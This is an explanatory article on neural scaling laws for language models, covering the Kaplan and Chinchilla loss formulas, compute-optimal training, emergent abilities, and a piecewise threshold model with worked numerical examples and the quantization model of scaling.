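# Piecewise scaling curves: forecasting AI performance when capabilities appear at compute thresholds

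## Scaling laws, compute-optimal training and emergent abilities

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size, the amount of data it was trained on and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers fit such formulas to a series of small training runs and use them to predict the results of larger runs that have not yet been done. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the formulas very accurately describe average skill at predicting text, but they predict particular abilities much less accurately. In some early model families, for example, smaller models could barely do three-digit addition, while larger ones clearly could. If many abilities behave like this, total performance may follow a piecewise scaling curve, which is made of separate segments, and a formula that fits one segment may not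 fit the next.

### Loss and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. During pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) so as to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. Pretraining loss is the model's average error at this task on text it has not seen. For a text of M tokens,

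L = −(1/M) × Σ ln p(correct token, given the tokens before it)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−2), about 14 percent. Some researchers instead quote perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats the two as equivalent and proposes them as a common yardstick for AI developers.

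Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, in FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a short way to estimate it. To process one token, a network with N parameters performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N operations per token, and for D training tokens

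C ≈ 6ND

By the 6ND rule, training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, but they make little difference. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) made a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND figure.

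### The laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann

The simplest scaling law is a pure power law, L = bC^(−c), where L is loss and C is compute. Multiplying compute by k always multiplies loss by k^(−c). Taking logarithms gives log L = log b − c log C, so the power law is a straight line with slope −c on logarithmic axes, and a forecaster can extrapolate by extending the line.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found three such lines, each valid when the other resources are not the bottleneck:

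- L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 for parameters
- L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 for tokens
- L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 for compute, with C in petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP)

The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters cuts loss by only about 5 percent, and using ten times the compute cuts it by about 11 percent. But the trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no visible bend. Other groups have since found power laws in vision as well as language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) tries to explain these findings.

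Kaplan and colleagues knew that their power laws could not hold indefinitely. Text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so loss has a floor above zero. The laws also contradicted each other when extrapolated. By their estimate, compute-efficient training used so little extra data that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the minimum predicted for that amount of data. The two curves crossed at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days (roughly 10^24 FLOP), give or take an order of magnitude. At least one of the laws had to fail by that point, although the measurements showed no sign of it.

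Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula with the floor built in:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, which is the entropy of the text. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

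Those constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the original paper's figures and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone inflated the data term by about 13 percent at 10^11 tokens. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the fitting program had also stopped too early. The calculations below use the refitted values, E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

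### The compute-optimal curve

With a fixed compute budget C, the choice of model size N determines the amount of training data, D = C/(6N). A very large model sees too few tokens, so the data term dominates the loss, while the network term dominates for a very small model. The loss is lowest at a size in between. Hoffmann and colleagues measured this by training models of many sizes at each of nine budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The resulting plots of loss against model size are called isoFLOP curves.

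The formula gives the bottom of the valley exactly. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero yields

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

which is the point where one percent more parameters and one percent more data would lower the loss equally. Solving for N and D:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With the refitted constants the two exponents are 0.51 and 0.49, so parameters and data should grow almost in step, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting these values back into the formula leaves a function of compute alone:

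L(C) = E + K × C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

The compute-optimal curve gives the lowest loss reachable at each compute budget when model size and the amount of training data are chosen as well as possible. The loss is about 1.82 + 2,700 × C^(−0.178), where C is compute. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the 1.82 floor.

DeepMind tested the prescription on a model well outside the fitted range. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on a large range of tasks. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the refitted formula recommends 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found three conflicting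 ways to count the parameters of Hoffmann's models. The counts differed by up to 15 percent, but the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter barely changed.

The constants themselves generalize less well. Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that any such fit holds only for one type of network, one data distribution and one training recipe, and that Hoffmann's formula cannot account for repeated training on the same data.

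Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73, much faster than Hoffmann's roughly C^0.50. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) shows how both exponents can come from the same loss formula. The paper simulates 20 models from Hoffmann's formula, but at Kaplan's small sizes and with Kaplan's way of counting parameters, which leaves out the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers). The fitted exponent is close to 0.73. Hoffmann's team similarly found that straight lines through the first, middle and last third of their compute-optimal points had different slopes. Extrapolating from a local fit can therefore mislead even when the curve bends only gently and no ability appears suddenly.

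The constant E produces exactly this kind of curvature. Take the refitted compute-optimal curve as the truth, and draw a pure power law through its values at 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP. The pure law has an exponent of 0.052, very near Kaplan's 0.050, and over the whole range of Hoffmann's isoFLOP budgets the two curves stay within 2 percent of each other. With a handful of noisy runs, a forecaster could easily fail to tell them apart. Further out they part company:

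| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, law with constant term | Loss, pure power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| 10^20 | 2.55 | 2.60 |
| 10^21 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 10^23 | 2.03 | 1.82 |
| 10^26 | 1.88 | 1.27 |

By 10^23 FLOP the pure law has already reached the floor that the other curve only approaches in the limit.

### From loss to abilities

People want language models to add numbers, answer questions or write programs, and researchers test these abilities separately from next-token prediction, on what they call downstream tasks. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's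 GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Reinforcement learning is only part of the difficulty. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a model could improve a great deal on the few tokens that require arithmetic while the average hardly moved. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". They compared this to economic growth, where steady growth in the total doesn't show which technologies produced it.

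In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent emergent abilities, which they defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. When plotted against compute, performance stays near random guessing, then rises well above it past some threshold. Extending the smaller models' trend would not have predicted this rise.

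Wei and colleagues' arithmetic example covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, until the 13-billion-parameter version, trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, did markedly better. In Google's LaMDA models, the same change came at about 10^23 FLOP. This difference suggests that the thresholds are not fixed properties of the tasks, and Wei and colleagues cautioned that better data or training could move them.

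A second case shows how a flat stretch can mislead. In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its full size of 175 billion parameters and about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different design. Google then scaled PaLM, a model of the same general design as GPT-3, to 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. PaLM scored above chance, which showed that more scale was sufficient.

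Over the same interval, from 3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, loss on the refitted compute-optimal curve falls from 1.99 to 1.94. (GPT-3 and PaLM did not lie on that curve, so this is only a rough indication of the size of the change.) This 3 percent decline gives no sign that a new ability will appear. On six of the emergent tasks, however, Wei and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance. Researchers dispute how much of the abruptness is real and how much comes from the scoring.

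Recent forecasts also relate a smooth measure, loss, to abilities that appear unevenly. On a test set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, a forecast that is much more specific about when capabilities will appear than about what they will be.

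If the training recipe stays the same, loss will probably continue along its curve through the next tenfold increase in compute. On a task where every model so far has scored at chance, scores may stay there or may rise, as they did on Word in Context between GPT-3 and PaLM. A forecaster cannot tell which will happen from the loss curve alone.

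## The piecewise model: how thresholds enter the aggregate curve

A forecaster who expects some abilities to appear suddenly can build them into the formula. The compute-optimal curve, L(C) = E + K × C^(−γ), consists of a floor and one term that shrinks as compute grows. The piecewise model adds a term for each capability that has a threshold:

L(C) = E + K × C^(−γ) + Σ δ_k × h_k(C)

Here δ_k is the extra loss a model has while it lacks capability k, C_k is the compute at which the capability begins to appear, and h_k(C) is the fraction of δ_k that remains at compute C. h_k is 1 below C_k, then either drops to 0 at once or declines gradually.

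The size of δ_k depends on how often the capability matters and how much it helps. If one token in a hundred depends on a skill, and lacking that skill raises the loss on those tokens by 2, then δ_k is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Three-digit addition surely affects far fewer tokens. If it affected one token in 100,000, with the same increase in loss, δ_k would be 0.00002. By comparison, the refitted compute-optimal curve falls by about 0.07 between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP.

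A weighted average of test scores has the same structure, except that the evaluator chooses the weights. If arithmetic is one of five equally weighted tests, it accounts for a fifth of the total. An ability can therefore have an obvious effect on a benchmark average even when its effect on pretraining loss is too small to see.

The closest published formula is in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory. The formula approximates aggregate loss at a given scale as the sum of the frequencies of the skills a model has not yet learned. This is the piecewise model with no smooth term and with every h_k dropping straight to zero.

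In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) studied an artificial problem in which the total loss is exactly the sum of each skill's loss times its frequency. Each input is a string of bits. Some of the bits specify which skill is needed, and each skill is to determine whether three particular other bits contain an odd or even number of ones. In their simplified model of a network, the loss declines with training on skills the network has room for and stays at its full value on the rest, however long training continues.

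The sum is exact because every input tests exactly one skill. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, object that this assumption may be very different from real text, where one passage can require several skills. If two skills are useful only together, learning only one doesn't reduce the loss, and the δ terms no longer simply add. So the piecewise formula is best treated as an approximation for capabilities that are fairly separate.

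### Jumps and kinks

If h_k drops from 1 to 0 at C_k, the curve has a jump. Between two jumps the loss is

L(C) = (E + the δ's of all capabilities not yet acquired) + K × C^(−γ)

so every segment has the same smooth term and only the constant differs. A researcher who fits the first segment will find a constant equal to E plus all the δ's, and could easily mistake it for the entropy of the text.

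A jump changes the level of the curve by δ_k but leaves the rate of improvement alone. Per unit of ln C, the loss falls by γK × C^(−γ) both just before the jump and just after it. On logarithmic axes the slope does change, because it measures improvement relative to the current loss:

slope on log axes = −γK × C^(−γ) / L(C)

The denominator is smaller after the jump, so the line becomes steeper by the ratio of the old loss to the new one.

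If h_k instead declines as a power law above the threshold, h_k = (C/C_k)^(−ρ), the curve has a kink. It is continuous at C_k, but the rate of improvement per unit of ln C rises abruptly there from γK × C_k^(−γ) to γK × C_k^(−γ) + ρδ_k. Above the threshold, the extra steepness fades as the remaining part of δ_k shrinks.

How long this takes depends heavily on ρ. Zhao and Ren (2026) calculate in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that halving any power-law term requires 2^(1/exponent) times the resource. Removing half of δ_k therefore takes twice the compute if ρ = 1, but 49 times the compute if ρ = 0.178, the exponent of the refitted compute-optimal curve.

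When ρ equals γ, the two shrinking terms merge into one power law with a larger coefficient, K + δ_k × C_k^γ. The curve above the threshold then looks like an ordinary scaling law, and the threshold can't be detected from data on that side alone, however much there is. Real curves may also bend gradually at the threshold rather than at a sharp corner. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) allows for this with a formula whose sharpness is adjustable.

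The smooth term is uncertain too. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula fits Hoffmann's own runs well, but predicts the loss of larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute grows. So a large run that lands below the extrapolated curve is weak evidence of a threshold, because the smooth term may have been extrapolated incorrectly.

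### A threshold in pretraining loss

The quantity with the threshold need not be compute. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, put the threshold in pretraining loss. Their rule for a task score, rescaled so that random guessing counts as 0, is

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls.

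The team trained more than 30 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and nearly the same design. The three main models had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters. The team trained the two smaller ones on 3 trillion tokens each and the largest on 2.5 trillion, testing all three after about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used 12 tests for all the models, six in each language.

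On eight tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple-choice exams in many subjects, and an English and a Chinese version of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On these, all three main models stayed at the level of random guessing (25 percent on MMLU, which has four options per question) until their loss fell to about 2.2. After that the scores rose gradually, so Du and colleagues found a kink in the score. Their rule would also permit a jump if f were already well above 0 at the threshold.

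This experiment gives good support for using loss rather than model size or compute. The results of the three main models fall on a common curve when plotted against loss. The 1.5-billion-parameter model began to improve at the same loss as the 32-billion-parameter model, which is evidence against a size threshold between the two. On most tests, the results separate when plotted against compute. This is expected if loss is the relevant variable, because the smallest model was trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the compute-optimal ratio, and so reached a higher loss than a compute-optimal model would have with the same compute.

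All 28 smaller models stayed near chance on the four tests, so the evidence for a threshold at 2.2 comes from only three training runs. Du and colleagues could not check the threshold on public models, because the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers did not release the intermediate versions needed for the comparison. The models from those three runs also showed a clear turning point on three further tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent.

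The loss threshold of 2.2 does not carry over to other models, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the text. On the refitted Hoffmann curve, reaching a loss of 2.2 takes about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, but the largest of Du's 28 smaller runs used 9 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND rule and still scored near chance. Small errors in the threshold also cause large errors in the compute estimate. On the Hoffmann curve, lowering the loss from 2.25 to 2.20 takes twice the compute.

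Models with equal loss may also not have equal ability. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) agree that models with the same pretraining loss tend to perform alike, but call the relationship "far from absolute". They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. Their results also depended on the text they used to measure loss. On a test of conversational question answering, one training corpus looked better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on program code. A loss threshold is therefore meaningful only for a particular training recipe and a particular text for measuring loss.

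If the recipe is fixed, converting a loss threshold into compute is simple. Setting the compute-optimal loss equal to η gives

C_η = (K / (η − E))^(1/γ)

If the score rises in proportion to how far the loss has fallen below η, its gain is proportional to 1 − (C/C_η)^(−γ). With γ = 0.178, ten times the threshold compute gives roughly a third of the improvement that unlimited compute would give. Such a slow start would be easy to miss in a noisy test.

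Du and colleagues make a similar conversion to model size. If every model in a series is trained on the same number of tokens, each loss corresponds to one size, so a loss threshold is indistinguishable from a size threshold. The two thresholds behave differently once developers can also vary the data.

### Thresholds on the compute-optimal curve

Of all the ways to divide a budget C between model size and data, perhaps only some produce the ability. Write S(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β for the smooth loss in Hoffmann's formula, and S*(C) for its lowest value at budget C. A run that produces the ability has loss S, and a run that does not has loss S + δ. The best loss available is the lower of two numbers:

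L(C) = min[ S*(C) + δ, S_with(C) ]

where S_with(C) is the lowest smooth loss among runs that do produce the ability. If no run at that budget produces it, only the first number counts. The curve jumps if runs with the ability first become possible at some budget and the best of them is immediately better than the best run without it.

Suppose first that the ability depends on compute alone. Every run then gains it at the same threshold, including the compute-optimal run, so the loss jumps by the full δ and the best model size does not change.

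It is hard to see why an ability should depend on compute itself, since compute is only the product of model size and data. Nayak and Varshney derive a compute threshold for the ability to combine skills. In their theory, two skills become linked when they occur together in enough training texts. Once enough pairs are linked, most skills suddenly join into a single connected network, and the model can combine nearly any of them. The threshold can be stated in terms of compute alone only because the theory increases model size and data in equal proportion, along the compute-optimal path. A developer who chose a different ratio would presumably reach the threshold at a different amount of compute.

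A threshold in loss gives a jump of δ too. As budgets grow, the compute-optimal run is the first to reach η, so the ability arrives exactly on the best curve, at the budget where S*(C) = η. If it then improves gradually, as in Du's tests, the curve has a kink at that budget instead. (Here η refers to the smooth loss. Using total loss would only shift its value by δ.)

Model size is different, because a developer need not wait until the threshold size N* is also the best size. An oversized model trained on less data can cross the threshold early. Its smooth loss is higher than necessary, but it avoids the penalty δ. Crossing becomes worthwhile at the budget C_1 where these two costs are equal:

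S(N*, C_1/(6N*)) − S*(C_1) = δ

At C_1 the curve switches from one smooth piece to a steeper one. This makes a kink rather than a jump, because the two options have equal loss there. The best model size, however, jumps from the old optimum up to N*. It then stays at N*, with all additional compute going into data, until the budget reaches the level at which N* would have been the best size anyway. From there the ordinary rule applies again, and the curve has no second kink because the two pieces meet with equal slopes.

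A threshold in data alone works the same way with the roles reversed: the developer trains an undersized model on more tokens.

If an ability requires both N* parameters and D* tokens, nobody can cross early by trading one for the other. The smallest sufficient budget is 6N*D*, and at that budget only one run qualifies, the corner point with exactly N* parameters and D* tokens. This run usually isn't the compute-optimal one, so it has some extra smooth loss. The resulting jump is

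δ − [S(N*,D*) − S*(6N*D*)]

If the corner point lies on the compute-optimal path, the extra loss is zero and the jump is the full δ. If the extra loss exceeds δ, the first run with the ability is worse overall than the best run without it, so the curve has no jump, only a kink at a somewhat larger budget.

In Nam's simplified model, a network learns a skill only if it has room for the skill and the training data contain an example. Compute is size times training time, and the best use of a budget is to train just long enough to learn the last skill the network has room for. A skill's size and training-time requirements are therefore met at about the same budget, which suggests that the corner points in this model lie close to the compute-optimal path.

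### A worked case

Take Hoffmann's formula with the refitted constants, an ability worth δ = 0.02, and a threshold of 10 billion parameters. According to the formula, 10 billion is the best size at a budget of 1.21 × 10^22 FLOP, with 202 billion tokens and a smooth loss of 2.131. At smaller budgets a 10-billion-parameter model is oversized, and its loss is

1.82 + 482/(10^10)^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366 = 1.980 + 2,085/D^0.366, with D = C/(6 × 10^10)

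This equals S*(C) + 0.02 at 2.27 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a fifth of the budget at which 10 billion parameters would normally be optimal. At that point, a model with 4.2 billion parameters trained on 89 billion tokens, without the ability, has the same loss (2.260) as a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 38 billion tokens, with the ability. With slightly more compute, the larger model has the lower loss. The curve becomes 37 percent steeper here, falling by 0.103 instead of 0.075 per unit of ln C.

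The table compares this with a threshold in compute at 1.21 × 10^22 FLOP:

| Budget (FLOP) | Best size, size threshold | Tokens, size threshold | Loss, size threshold | Loss, compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 2.326 | 2.326 |
| 2.27 × 10^21 | 4.2 or 10 billion | 89 or 38 billion | 2.260 | 2.260 |
| 5 × 10^21 | 10 billion | 83 billion | 2.190 | 2.205 |
| 1.21 × 10^22 | 10 billion | 202 billion | 2.131 | 2.131 (2.151 just before) |
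| 3 × 10^22 | 15.9 billion | 314 billion | 2.085 | 2.085 |

By 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about three quarters of the 0.02 has disappeared. A laboratory that spaced its runs a factor of ten apart in compute could not tell this kink from a jump.

A data requirement can change the curve. If the ability also needs 80 billion tokens, the corner point is at 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP and has an extra smooth loss of 0.005, so the curve jumps by 0.015 there. If it needs only 30 billion, the extra loss at the corner is 0.027, which is more than the ability reduces the loss. The curve then has its kink at 2.27 × 10^21 FLOP, as it would without a data requirement, because the best run with the ability already uses 38 billion tokens at that point.

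Less valuable abilities produce fainter kinks. For δ = 0.001, crossing early is worthwhile only within a factor of 1.5 of the normal budget, and the curve steepens by just 8 percent. This is because the bottom of an isoFLOP valley is nearly flat, so moving slightly away from the best size barely raises the loss, but moving far away raises it by much more than such a small δ could offset.

These results follow from the definitions and the fitted constants, not from measurements, so they provide no evidence that any real ability has a size threshold. The compute at which a size threshold falls also depends on the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated from their isoFLOP curves that a compute-optimal model with 10 billion parameters takes 1.32 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is close to the figure used here. Their original formula, whose constants Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected, gave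 2.46 × 10^22 FLOP.

The derivation affects how to read existing plots of emergent abilities. Hoffmann and colleagues observed that most developers of large models before Chinchilla trained on about 300 billion tokens, largely regardless of model size. A size threshold produces the full jump in such a series because the amount of data never adjusts. It also produces the full jump in a series that keeps strictly to 20 tokens per parameter. An abrupt change across either kind of series is therefore compatible with a best possible curve that has only a kink.

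IsoFLOP curves would be more informative. With a size threshold of 10 billion parameters and a budget of 5 × 10^21 FLOP, loss plotted against model size has two low points, 2.205 at 6.3 billion parameters and 2.190 at 10 billion, where it drops suddenly. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to each of their isoFLOP curves, and a parabola has only one low point.

### A numerical example

A single large jump is easier to follow with round numbers. Suppose that aggregate loss is

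L(C) = (C/10^20)^(−0.05) + 0.2 below 10^24 FLOP

L(C) = (C/10^20)^(−0.05) from 10^24 FLOP onwards

In the piecewise model's notation, E = 0, K = 10, γ = 0.05, and there is one capability with δ = 0.2 and a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The exponent γ is the one Kaplan and colleagues found for compute. The other values are invented, and the jump is far larger than one capability would plausibly cause in pretraining loss. A jump this large is more realistic for a benchmark average in which the capability has a large weight.

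| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Slope on log axes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.200 | −0.042 |
| 10^22 | 0.994 | −0.040 |
| 10^23 | 0.908 | −0.039 |
| just below 10^24 | 0.831 | −0.038 |
| 10^24 | 0.631 | −0.050 |
| 10^25 | 0.562 | −0.050 |
| 10^26 | 0.501 | −0.050 |

At the threshold the loss falls by 24 percent. Without this drop, the first segment would not reach 0.631 until about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Yet there is no sign of the change in the first four rows. The slope becomes slightly shallower as compute grows, as it does on any curve approaching a floor. A forecaster with runs only below 10^24 FLOP would see a power law with a constant term of 0.2, just the shape to expect from Hoffmann's work, and could not tell that the constant was temporary.

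## When many small thresholds add up to one smooth power law

If a capability lowered the loss by 0.2 at a single threshold, anyone who trained models on both sides of that threshold would notice. Measured loss curves have no such drops. Thresholds may be rare or nonexistent, or there may be a very large number of them, each with an effect too small to see. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that many small thresholds can produce an ordinary scaling law.

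### The quantization model

The model assumes that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a procedure, and that a network either has a piece or lacks it. Michaud and colleagues call the pieces quanta, but "skills" is close enough. Networks learn the skills in order of usefulness, so a larger network has everything a smaller one has, plus some more. Finally, the frequencies with which text calls on the skills follow a power law:

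p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

p_k is the probability that a randomly chosen token depends on the k-th most common skill. ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If α is 0.5, the most common skill matters for 38 percent of tokens, the second for 14 percent and the hundredth for 0.04 percent.

In the simplest version, every token depends on exactly one skill. The loss on that token is b before the network learns the skill and a afterwards. A network with the first n skills then has an average loss of

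L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + ...)

For large n, an integral approximates the sum well. The integral of x^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α, so

L_n ≈ a + [(b − a) / (α ζ(α+1))] × n^(−α)

The reducible loss, the part above the floor a, is therefore proportional to n^(−α). In the notation of the piecewise model, δ_k = (b − a) × p_k. As in Zhao's formula, there is no separate smooth term, because the steps add up to a smooth curve. The term K × C^(−γ) in a fitted scaling law could therefore come entirely from thresholds. The power law does not depend much on a and b being the same for all skills. Michaud and colleagues tried several other assumptions and got exact or approximate power laws, some with a small logarithmic correction.

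If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills n that fit in a network is proportional to its parameter count N, so the reducible loss is proportional to N^(−α). The exponent α then describes how loss falls with parameter count, as it does in Hoffmann's formula.

For data, suppose that a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of skill k, so the last skill learned is the one for which D × p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^(−(α+1)), this gives

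n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and a reducible loss proportional to D^(−α/(α+1))

The same exponent applies to the number of training steps in a single pass through the data, if the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

The exponent for compute follows from the formula for the compute-optimal curve, γ = αβ/(α+β). Substituting β = α/(α+1) gives γ = α/(α+2).

These relations can be tested because they require the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent. The constants that Hoffmann's team originally published, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, fit fairly well, since 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25. The refitted constants don't fit, because a parameter exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.26 and the refitted value is 0.366. Kaplan's exponents, 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data, are also in the wrong order. However, the predicted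 relation assumes that every skill needs the same capacity and the same number of examples. Those simplifications could easily explain the mismatch, so it is weak evidence against the general idea of discrete skills.

### How visible is one skill?

Just before a network learns skill n, its reducible loss is proportional to p_n + p_(n+1) + ... Learning the skill removes the first term. The fraction removed is

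p_n / (p_n + p_(n+1) + ...) ≈ n^(−(α+1)) / (n^(−α)/α) = α/n

With α = 0.5, the hundredth skill removes half a percent of the remaining reducible loss. The steps also get closer together. Since the number of skills learned grows as C^(1/(α+2)), each new skill requires a smaller proportional increase in compute than the one before:

| Skill learned | Reducible loss removed | Extra compute to reach the next skill | Skills gained from ten times the compute |
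|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 5% | 27% | 15 |
| 100th | 0.5% | 2.5% | 151 |
| 1,000th | 0.05% | 0.25% | 1,512 |

A laboratory that spaces its runs a factor of ten apart in compute would therefore pass about 150 thresholds between one run and the next, and its points would lie on a power law with an exponent of 0.2. At 10^23 FLOP, the refitted compute-optimal curve is about 0.21 above its floor, so a step of half a percent would lower the loss by about 0.001. The next tenfold increase in compute lowers it by about 0.07.

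The aggregate jumps visibly only if one skill carries much more weight than its place in the sequence suggests, or if many skills share a threshold. In a network that has learned about 1,000 skills, with α = 0.5, a single skill would need about 200 times the usual weight at that point to remove 10 percent of the remaining reducible loss. A skill that common should have come near the start of the sequence, so one skill can cause a large late jump only if it is both very useful for predicting text and unusually hard to learn. The same drop could occur if about 235 ordinary skills arrived together, perhaps because they all depend on the same prerequisite.

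None of this applies to benchmark averages, where the evaluator chooses the weights.

### Parity problems

The bit-string problem that Nam and colleagues solved exactly is multitask sparse parity, which comes from Michaud's paper. Michaud and colleagues designed it so that the data would satisfy their theory's assumptions, then tested whether real networks behave as the theory predicts. They used 500 subtasks, each based on its own three bits out of 100. The subtask frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

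The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The networks failed at each subtask below a certain size or amount of data and succeeded above it. These thresholds roughly followed the subtasks' frequency, with the more common ones learned first. The mean loss nevertheless fell smoothly along a power law. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because the random starting values influenced which subtasks a network learned.

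This shows that abrupt learning can add up to a smooth total, but not that language has the same structure, since the experimenters built the power law into the data.

Nam and colleagues explain why each skill arrives abruptly in the first place. Their simplified model has two adjustable numbers per skill, and the product of the two is the skill's strength. Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other, so a skill that starts near zero grows very slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off. As a fraction of its full value, the strength of skill k after training time T is

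s_k(T) = 1 / [1 + (1/s_k(0) − 1) × e^(−g p_k T)]

where g depends on the learning rate. This is an S-shaped (sigmoidal) curve. Frequency and time enter only as the product p_k × T, so a skill half as common follows the same curve but takes twice as long. Skill k therefore emerges at a time proportional to k^(α+1).

Adding up the S-curves gives a total loss that falls as T^(−α/(α+1)), as in the quantization model. When compute is used optimally, a network with room for N skills trains just long enough to learn the last of them, which takes time proportional to N^(α+1). Compute C is size times time, so it grows as N^(α+2), while the loss falls as N^(−α). The loss therefore falls as C^(−α/(α+2)), the same exponent derived above by a different route.

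The S-curves overlap, which smooths the total further. Suppose α = 0.6 and every skill starts at a ten-thousandth of its full strength. By the time the tenth skill has reached 95 percent, skills 11 to 15 have all passed 5 percent. So after the first few skills, the loss during a training run doesn't have even small separate steps.

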